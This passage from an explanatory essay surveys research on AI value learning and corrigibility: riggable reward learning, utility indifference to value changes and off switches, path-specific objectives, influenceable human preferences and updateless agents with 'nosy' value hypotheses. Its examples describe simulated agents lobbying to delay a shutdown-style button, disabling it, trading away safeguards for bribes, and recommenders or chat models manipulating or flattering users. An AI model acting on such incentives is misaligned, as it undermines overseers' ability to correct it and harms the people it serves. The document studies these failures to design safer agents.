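
Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns, but the child asks the mother because it compares 9 with 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward like this one, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept one. A particular agent with a riggable process may therefore avoid such a loss, but only because its payoffs happen to be favourable.

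They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If designers tell an AI to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the AI can write its own. If they tell it to maximise what someone would have written had they never switched the AI on, writing in the envelope no longer affects its goal. More generally, the designers pick a default policy and define the right reward function as the one the AI would have learned by following that policy.

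Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in a small grid containing both parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the ordinary agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money, and scored 9.5. The counterfactual agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent asked neither. It stayed undecided and took the money, which it valued at 4.9 although the true value was −0.1. When all four combinations were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

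These "real" scores depend on the default policy. If the default had been to ask the father, the ordinary agent would have asked the right parent in the last case. The designers must also get the definition right in advance, including what counts as a parent and as asking. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the method conflicts with letting people correct an AI's values later.

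### Compensating an agent for the change

Designers of an early AI may want to correct its values through something simple, such as a field they type into, but the AI can influence what that field contains. Armstrong's 2014 post *Proper value learning through indifference* proposes removing what the AI could gain by interfering.

The post starts with someone who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound does a tenth as much good at Oxfam. If somebody else gives £9 to the foundation, the donor loses nothing by sending their own £10 to Oxfam. A designer can pay an AI for changing its values in a similar way, but in utility. Let v be its present utility function, w the new one and C the sum of any earlier payments. When the change happens,

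U = v + C becomes U = w + E(v|no change) − E(w|change) + C.

Suppose a farm robot weeds the wheat, and the farmer may tell it to prune the orchard instead. It expects a utility of 10 from weeding if its values stay the same and 4 from pruning if they change. The constant is 10 − 4 = 6, so the robot expects 4 + 6 = 10 after the change. It would also get 10 by hiding from the farmer to avoid the instruction, or less if hiding took any effort. After the change, the constant is the same for every option, so the robot prunes as well as it can.

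The robot's earlier actions can alter the constant:

| What the robot does before the change | Expected from weeding without a change | Expected from pruning after the change | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as usual | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sharpens the pruning saw | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Finds a better way to weed | 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Burns the saw to weed slightly better | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

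Only the value of weeding affects the total, so the robot acts as if the change will never happen. That makes it willing to wreck the orchard for a tiny gain in the wheat. Armstrong accepts this as a requirement of indifference, though he grants it may be undesirable.

The charity example suggests a slightly different formula, which the post tries first and rejects. This formula subtracts the expected value of v after the change instead of the expected value of w. Suppose w is v minus 10. The robot's behaviour would stay the same, so the two expectations of v would cancel and it would receive no compensation. But its utility would fall by 10, so it would resist the change.

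Armstrong had used a similar idea in 2010 to make an AI indifferent to its off switch. In the 2015 version, the signal to change values passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, so "no change" is a real possibility with a definite expected utility. He proves that the agent maximises its old utility function before the change and its new one afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof assumes that the agent can produce only a bounded amount of utility.

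One commenter on the post objected that this is like making the AI almost certain that the change won't happen, and so has the same problems as false beliefs. The reply was that the AI knows what will happen, but its utility function makes it ignore the fact. Ignoring the change is better than disbelieving it if false beliefs would spread to the AI's other reasoning, but in both cases the robot fails to prepare for the orchard.

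The same commenter preferred an ordinary Bayesian model in which what people want causes what they say. An AI with such a model would know that a forced answer is poor evidence of what people want, so it would have no reason to force one. This approach is close to uninfluenceable learning. Another commenter doubted that an AI could easily tell where its interference takes effect in such a model, especially when modelling a person's mind.

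### Guarding the channel

An indifferent AI has no motive to attack or protect the channel through which people change its values. Another commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* worried that the AI wouldn't resist a saboteur, or might overwrite its own utility function to free up memory. The reply was that designers specify which changes bring compensation, such as those that follow a conversation with particular people, and the AI resists all others.

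That protects the AI's values from unauthorised changes, but it doesn't ensure that authorised changes remain possible. Soares and three co-authors, including Armstrong, raised this objection in their 2015 paper on corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction by the people in charge. As Armstrong reports it, the agent might not maintain the machinery for updating its values, or might build other agents that lack it. He thought a small adjustment might solve the problem. He also conceded that an indifferent AI might dismantle its off switch for raw materials, so designers would need further safeguards. Still, he considered it very valuable that the AI would not aim to disable the switch.

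Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reports a proof by Soares and his co-authors that the designs they considered gave agents no adequate reason to pass the shutdown behaviour on to successors. He attributes part of this result to their model, in which the utility function is outside the world, where nothing can damage it. In his own model, the reward function is part of the world, so the agent has a reason to protect it, since a successor with different goals would do worse by the agent's present standards.

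Holtman simulates an AI that runs a car factory. The AI gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that makes petrol cars worth −2. At each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button later. Lobbying means giving up one petrol car, worth 2 points, while delaying the press by a whole step gains about 10. When one round of lobbying delayed the press by half a step, the AI lobbied from the start.

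A designer could remove the incentive by making electric cars worth 2 after the press, since the factory would then earn 20 per step both before and after. But when they were worth 2.5, the AI lobbied for an earlier press, so the value has to be exactly right. Holtman instead has the AI calculate a compensating term when someone presses the button, following Armstrong's idea. With this term, the AI didn't lobby even when one round could delay the press by five steps.

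The AI also protected its compensating term, but would delete it for a large enough offer. When a visitor offered it free petrol cars to do so, it refused four but accepted six, then went back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for altering its own reward function, it held out for about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a large penalty also makes extortion easier, since the AI would give up two cars to avoid even an implausible threat to its reward function. The AI was also willing to disable the button if doing so happened to raise production by 1%. He therefore recommends building the button so that interfering with it uses substantial resources.

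### Scoring an agent as if it had changed nothing

Compensation applies to changes in the AI's own utility function. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses influence on any delicate part of the world, including a person's preferences. The paper calls a part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence could easily harm it.

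A diagram of the problem has four points: the agent's act, the ordinary state of the world, the delicate state Z and the reward. Arrows run from the act to both kinds of state, and from both kinds of state to the reward. An ordinary agent is rewarded for its effects through both, so it may change Z to raise its reward. A path-specific objective leaves out the arrow from the act to Z, along with any indirect route between them. It scores the act by the reward that would have followed if Z had developed as it would under a default act. The agent's choice therefore doesn't affect the Z used for scoring, although the agent can still respond to Z.

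For example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and score the agent as if the push hadn't moved the person, the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

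Farquhar and colleagues treat uninfluenceable reward learning as a special case of their method, in which the delicate state is the reward function. The method also needs a default for the delicate state. They suggest choosing one by simulating what would happen under a policy the designers trust, using a rule for how the state usually develops, or freezing the state at its present value.

These methods can give different answers. Suppose a farmer values a row of carrots at 5 and a row of beans at 3, but is reading a book that will lead the farmer to value beans at 6. A planting robot plants carrots if it freezes the farmer's current values, and beans if it predicts what the farmer would think without its involvement. Simulation seems the most principled method, but it requires a good model of the farmer and a trustworthy policy. Experiments can't generally identify these effects over more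 than one step, so the designers must also make assumptions they can't test directly.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the three defaults in a simulated recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and simulating a random recommender worked slightly better than the other two. But preferences still drifted. They drifted even when the recommendations were completely random, because an agent can change people without having an incentive to. The method is safe only if the delicate state is what they call stable, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm, and they have no general way to prove this.

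### When people's values change

Uninfluenceable learning assumes that there is a fixed fact to learn. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that people's preferences change and that AI systems can change them. They add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the Markov decision process. The AI's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. They call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under the reward function of every θ the person could reach.

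In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective.

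Planning only one or two steps ahead would spare Bob, because the AI wouldn't have time to recover the initial 100. But clickbait brings clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so it appeals more to an AI that looks only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight objectives instead of relying on the length of the plan:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
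|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still influence them |
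| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves its development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Allows quick forms of influence and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, which someone selects as correct | Someone has to select it |
| ParetoUD | That of every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

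They compare the usual way of training language models on human judgements to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. The model can then get a better judgement by flattering the reader or hiding information.

The envelope that shows what people would have written without the AI is close to natural shifts reward, and Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with that reward. Their second example, adapted from Parfit, shows how this approach can go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that judges by his present preferences, or by those he would have if left alone, encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and rates each further step at −10. Derek's preferences changed because they were fulfilled, even though the AI had no incentive to change them as such.

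Compensation would handle Bob better than real-time reward does. If the AI converted him, it would lose 100 by his original evaluation, and the constant would cancel anything it gained by his new one, so it would have no motive to change him. But if somebody else converted Bob, an indifferent AI would switch to showing him as many conspiracy theories as he wanted. Its designers would still have to decide whether it should serve Bob as he was before the conversion or as he is after it.

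Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD to avoid that decision. The AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI's doing nothing. Among the permitted policies, it shouldn't choose one if every version would rate another higher. The AI could help Bob with his tax return if both versions of him would be glad of it. It couldn't show him conspiracy theories, because the original Bob objects. But if the versions disagree about everything the AI can do, it has to do nothing.

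Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, and that there may be no definitive notion of the best policy when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. Bob's ratings could equally describe someone who dreads starting physiotherapy and is later glad to continue. A rule based only on the ratings would treat the two cases alike, so a designer who wants to allow the physiotherapy and forbid the conspiracy theories has to specify what makes only the first change legitimate.

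## Value hypotheses that care about other possible worlds

An updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best from its starting probabilities. It may therefore fail to act on the right values even if it can't change which values are right and finds out what they are within seconds. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) begins with someone who wants a superintelligence to use updateless decision theory (UDT) and also wants it to learn human values, because people can't write them down. The two wishes seem to conflict, since an updateless agent doesn't seem to learn from evidence.

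### Puppies and rainbows

Suppose that people value either puppies or rainbows, and the designers think the two are equally likely. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. If people value puppies, filling the universe with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. In each case, the one people don't value is worth nothing. The AI will be able to tell which world it is in within three seconds of starting up.

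| Policy | Value if rainbows are right | Value if puppies are right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make whichever is right | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make whichever is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to look at the evidence and make whatever it shows people value. An updateless agent therefore acts like an ordinary value learner, although it never changes its probabilities.

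Now suppose each hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in the world where it is false. If the rainbow hypothesis is true, rainbows are worth 100 in the rainbow world and another 100 in the puppy world. Puppies are likewise worth 90 in each world if the puppy hypothesis is true.

| Policy | Value if rainbows are right | Value if puppies are right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
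| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make whichever is right | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make whichever is wrong | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless agent now always makes rainbows, even in the puppy world, where it sees conclusive evidence that people want puppies. Under its starting probabilities, making puppies there adds 0.5 × 90 = 45 to the policy's expected value, while making rainbows there adds 0.5 × 100 = 50, all of it from a hypothesis that the agent has refuted.

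Demski credits the discovery to Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher who named such hypotheses "nosy neighbours". Even an improbable nosy hypothesis can determine what the AI does. If the rainbow hypothesis had a probability of only 1% but assigned rainbows a value of 10,000 in each world, making rainbows in the puppy world would add 100 to expected utility, while making puppies there would add 89.1. This can also happen when only one hypothesis is nosy. With the original numbers, the AI always makes rainbows if only the rainbow hypothesis is nosy, but it makes whichever is right if only the puppy hypothesis is nosy.

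According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), an updateless agent acts as if it had updated on an observation if its choice after that observation has a negligible effect on the probabilities of other observations and on the expected utility it would get after them. The first version of the example meets this condition, but the second doesn't, because making rainbows in the puppy world raises the value of the rainbow world.

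They illustrate the difference with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega, a predictor, shows the agent some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then tosses it for real. On heads, Omega asks for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. But if Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay. A nosy hypothesis is like the second case because value under it also depends on what the agent would do after seeing evidence it never actually saw.

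### How one world can contain facts about another

A value learner's utility function scores each world by the values that are right in that world. In the puppy world, it counts puppies, and the rainbow hypothesis has no effect on the score. It may therefore seem impossible for a hypothesis to value things in a world where it is false.

But *Geometric UDT* treats a world as an assignment of true or false to every proposition, including, in the rainbow world, propositions about what the AI would have done in the puppy world. For example, someone in the rainbow world might run a detailed simulation of the puppy world. A utility function that counts simulated rainbows then scores the rainbow world higher if the AI's policy is to make rainbows in the puppy world too.

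Mathematics could provide the connection even without a simulation. If mathematical statements are true or false, some of them describe what a computation like the puppy world would produce, whether or not anyone runs it. Someone who cares about abstract patterns in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules), not just those on actual screens, already has nosy values in this sense. Most computations give the same result whatever the AI does. The exceptions contain a good model of the AI, so their results depend on its policy.

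Beliefs can have the same effect as values. Suppose the agent thinks that in the puppy world, Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies depending on what the agent does in the simulation. Then even a hypothesis on which only the puppies around the agent matter gives it a reason to care what it would do in the rainbow world.

None of this applies to distant galaxies, which are in the same world as the AI. A hypothesis can value them without being nosy.

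### Is it irrational to have nosy values?

Demski discussed the problem earlier in an online exchange about vegetarianism. Suppose an agent considers two possible worlds, one where vegetarianism is right and one where eating meat is right. A nosy vegetarian hypothesis gives negative value to meat-eating in both worlds, while one that isn't nosy does so only in the first.

One participant thought it was irrational for a value hypothesis to care about other possible worlds, comparing it to thanking Zeus for revealing that cows have feelings, then adding that eating them would have been wrong even if he had revealed that they didn't. Another defended such preferences, arguing that if you came across a mathematical universe where an agent had concluded that torture was good, you could reasonably hope that a cosmic ray would strike the agent and reverse its goal. But the same participant warned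 against including such hypotheses in an updateless agent's starting probabilities, because false hypotheses would then dictate part of what the agent does in our world.

The sceptic instead proposed an ordinary model of moral uncertainty. It has one world where eating cows is acceptable and one where it isn't, with no nosy preferences, and the agent receives fallible evidence about which world it is in. A computer's report that cows have no feelings could be the result of a glitch, in which case eating them would still be wrong. If the two worlds start out equally likely and the computer is wrong 10% of the time, the agent should still give a 10% probability to cows having feelings after such a report.

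This model explains a lot of what sounds like nosiness, since people who say that eating cows would be wrong "even if I had been told otherwise" may only mean that the report could be false. But it doesn't explain the torture case, because someone who hopes for the cosmic ray objects to torture in the other world and isn't worried that they have misjudged it in their own.

### Being open-minded about the starting probabilities

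Nosy values are one case of a wider problem for updateless agents with poor starting probabilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study agents that commit to a policy before they have thought of some relevant possibilities. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against an opponent who can predict her. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. An ordinary predictor swerves if she will keep going whatever happens, so she commits to keeping going. Then the opponent keeps going too, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be crazy and never swerve.

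An open-minded agent now asks what probability it should have given this possibility at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best then. In the example, Alice loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves while the opponent keeps going, so she should swerve if she ought to have given crazy predictors a probability above 10%. She does this without updating on the opponent's behaviour.

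But an ordinary predictor can exploit her by refusing to swerve, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves herself. Macé and his co-authors prove that no rule can always both avoid this exploitation and follow the policy that looks best by the revised starting probabilities. They prefer to follow the policy, and leave open whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes an agent that Omega asks for another $100 every week, forever, on the basis of the same coin toss. An updateless agent pays every time, though after a hundred weeks the heads branch may no longer seem worth the money. In a stranger example, an agent starts with a 50% probability of being on Earth and a 50% probability of being in a world run by lizards who reward agents that update. If it would face the usual counterfactual mugging on Earth, paying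 is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 on average. If the lizards give $6,000 to agents that would refuse to pay, refusing is worth 0.5 × $6,000 = $3,000. The agent therefore refuses even when it is on Earth, where it can't receive the lizards' reward.

To learn, an agent must start by giving some probability to a wide range of possible worlds, which will include many odd ones like the lizards'. One commenter replied that other worlds might reward the opposite behaviour and cancel the effect. Demski accepted that the original claim was overstated, but didn't expect everything to cancel.

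Another commenter thought ordinary UDT could learn perfectly well. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other loses $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which. An updateless AI will do the computation and open the envelope with the $100, or open neither if it doesn't have time. Demski used the puppies and rainbows example in this exchange to explain when the commenter was right and when nosy hypotheses would spoil the result. For the envelopes, a nosy hypothesis would have to say that the left one contains $100 even in the world where the money is in the right-hand one, and the commenter couldn't see how that made sense. Nosy values are easier to make sense of than nosy facts, because a person can want something to be true in a world where it isn't.

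### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's proposed remedy treats the hypotheses as if they were people negotiating over one policy. It uses a solution to bargaining problems due to the mathematician John Nash, and works as follows:

1. Divide the agent's starting probabilities into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Choose a fallback policy π_b, which applies if the negotiation fails. Demski suggests the policy of an agent that updates on evidence.
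3. For each possible policy π and each hypothesis, calculate the gain E(u|Hᵢ, π) − E(u|Hᵢ, π_b), where u is utility.
4. Multiply the gains together and choose the policy with the highest product.

The expected values in the third step are arithmetic averages over everything the agent is uncertain about within a hypothesis. The fourth step ranks policies by the product of the two expected values, which gives the same ranking as their geometric average, the square root of that product. The product is zero if the expected value under either hypothesis is zero, even when the arithmetic average of the two is high.

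Garrabrant (2022) uses the term "geometric rationality" for a family of techniques, including Nash bargaining, that tend to maximise geometric averages. Demski named the remedy after this work, though the connection is fairly loose.

The weekly mugging shows the difference between the two averages. Suppose Omega asks five times about the same toss, and the agent starts with $500. If it agrees k times, it ends with 500 − 100k dollars on tails and 500 + 10,000k on heads. The arithmetic average is highest if it agrees all five times, which leaves it with nothing on tails. With a fallback of $0 in each branch, the product of the two amounts is highest if it agrees twice, at 300 × 20,500 = 6,150,000.

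Demski also considers raising each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability before multiplying. This makes the result depend less on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. If the designer split the rainbow hypothesis into two identical hypotheses, each with half the probability, the simple product would count its gain twice. With the exponents, the two copies together would count as much as the original.

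### What the remedy does in the example

In the second version of the example, an agent that updates makes whichever product is right, so the fallback is worth 100 according to the rainbow hypothesis and 90 according to the puppy hypothesis.

| Policy | Gain if rainbows are right | Gain if puppies are right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | −100 | +90 | −9,000 |
| Always make rainbows | +100 | −90 | −9,000 |
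| Make whichever is right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make whichever is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remedy rules out making rainbows everywhere, but it leaves a tie between making what people value and making what they don't, because each hypothesis assigns as much value to its product in the other world as in its own. The AI should break the tie in favour of the fallback, and would do so automatically if each hypothesis assigned slightly less value to its product in the other world.

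The formula also needs a restriction. As one commenter pointed out, if a policy is worse than the fallback for two hypotheses, both gains are negative and their product is positive. In the first version of the example, always making the wrong product has gains of −100 and −90, for a product of 9,000, which is the highest of the four. Nash's solution avoids this by considering only policies that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, and the AI would have to do the same. (The commenter also worried that the version with powers would favour improbable hypotheses when the gains are below 1. But multiplying all of a hypothesis's utilities by a constant doesn't change which policy has the highest product, so the size of the gains can't matter in this way.)

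Under the restriction, no hypothesis has lower expected utility than it would if people had built an agent that updates, and trade may raise the expected utility of some. Suppose the puppy world is so misty that rainbows made there are worth 300 under the rainbow hypothesis, and the rainbow world is so fertile that puppies made there are worth 270 under the puppy hypothesis. The AI then makes the "wrong" product in each world, for gains of 200 and 180. People who value puppies will live among rainbows, and in return the AI would have made puppies if the other hypothesis had been true. This is a good deal for them if they really care that much about what happens in the other possible world, but a terrible one if the designer was mistaken about that.

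The chosen policy also maximises ordinary expected utility for some set of starting probabilities, though not necessarily the agent's own. In the second version of the example, these "fair" probabilities are 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies. All four policies then have an expected value of about 94.7, so making what people value is as good as any other policy. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that updatelessly optimises its whole policy never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the environment responds only to what the agent does and not to how it decides. This result would apply to an agent that used the fair probabilities from the start.

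### Should the agent accept the lopsided answer?

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* argued that always making rainbows is correct. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, there is no point in finding out, so the AI should make whichever product takes fewer resources. The commenter suspected that people reject this because they don't have fixed probabilities over values and instead want to follow a good process for working out what to value. On this view, a well-built AI would follow that process too.

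Demski replied that the answer depends on what the 50% means. If an even mixture of puppies and rainbows best describes what people want, the AI should make rainbows. But if people have definite values and the 50% only reflects ignorance of them, the AI should pursue those values. The commenter answered that this doesn't help if the true values are nosy either way. Demski conceded that the expected-utility argument for having the AI track people's values relies on those values not being nosy, but maintained that we know the remedy is better by our true values, whatever they turn out to be.

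That claim is too strong. If rainbows are right and the hypothesis is nosy, making rainbows everywhere is worth 200, while the remedy is worth only 100. The remedy is never worse if we count only the actual world, which gets rainbows under both policies if rainbows are right, and gets puppies instead of rainbows under the remedy if puppies are right. But counting only the actual world ignores the nosy part of the values. Demski's guarantee does establish that each hypothesis does at least as well as it would with an updating agent. The real disagreement is over whether that is worth giving up 5 points of expected value.

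Another reason to doubt the 5 points is that a utility function has no natural scale, so nothing in the two hypotheses determines how a rainbow's 100 compares with a puppy's 90. If the designer doubled the puppy hypothesis's numbers, the same updateless agent would fill both worlds with puppies, but the bargaining remedy would rank the policies exactly as before. A designer who has no principled way to put the two hypotheses on one scale therefore has a good reason to prefer the product.

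### Hypotheses that are exact opposites

The remedy works badly if one hypothesis is the negative of another. Suppose the designer adds two hypotheses, one on which more fountains are better and one on which fewer are better. Any policy that scores better on one scores worse on the other, so both have a gain of zero under every permitted policy. The product of the gains is then always zero, and the agent is indifferent between the fallback and any improvement on it, even a policy that would score much better on both the puppy and the rainbow hypotheses.

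If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no change is an improvement under all of them. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, which tends to use very broad sets of hypotheses, and suggests requiring improvement only under a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that almost certainly includes human values. Somebody would still have to choose the coalition. Failing to find an improvement is fairly mild, though, because the agent can fall back to behaving like an ordinary value learner.

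### The designer's options

The simplest option is to give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero. One commenter suggested telling the AI to match its own output to the values it observes, rather than aim for the right output across all possible worlds. This restores the first version of the example. But the true values may be nosy, in which case the AI would never learn them. Demski proposed "nice neighbours" as a name for hypotheses that aren't nosy, and another commenter objected that such neighbours don't care if everyone around them is being tortured. Exclusion is also hard to carry out. A hypothesis that assigns value to the welfare of simulated people seems reasonable, but it becomes nosy if somebody simulates another possible world.

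A designer could instead limit how much weight a hypothesis gives to worlds where it is false. If the rainbow hypothesis valued rainbows in the puppy world at n times their value in its own world, making rainbows in the puppy world would add 50n, compared with 45 for puppies. The AI would then learn correctly whenever n was below 0.9. In the earlier vegetarian discussion, Demski thought it plausible that nosiness limits itself, because a hypothesis with a fixed amount of concern must give less weight to its own world if it gives more to others. But if each hypothesis split its concern evenly between the two worlds, rainbows in the puppy world would still add 25, compared with 22.5 for puppies. No limit is safe in general, either. For a hypothesis with a probability of 1% that values rainbows at a million, n would have to be below about 0.009.

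Bargaining lets the designer keep nosy hypotheses without any one of them dominating the decision. It requires a sensible fallback, a rule for ties, some protection against opposed pairs, and a list of hypotheses that includes the true values. It also permits trades like the one between the misty world and the fertile one, so the designer has to be confident that any nosiness on the list is genuine.

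The last option is to let the agent update, at least about values. It would then make puppies in the puppy world, no matter how nosy the hypotheses were. It could stay updateless about coin tosses, and so would still pay in a counterfactual mugging. But commenters on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that anyone can tell in advance which updates are safe, since another agent might punish any of them. Demski considers a compromise in which the agent is updateless but gradually revises its starting probabilities to reflect the evidence, after a delay. The delay would have to end before the AI did anything irreversible, such as filling the universe with rainbows.

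In the three seconds before it learns which world it is in, an updating agent with nosy hypotheses would still calculate a value of 100 for always making rainbows and 95 for making whichever is right. If it could bind itself during that time, and expected simulations of it in other worlds to reflect the commitment, it would commit to rainbows. The designer would have to make sure the agent learned what people value before it could make such commitments.
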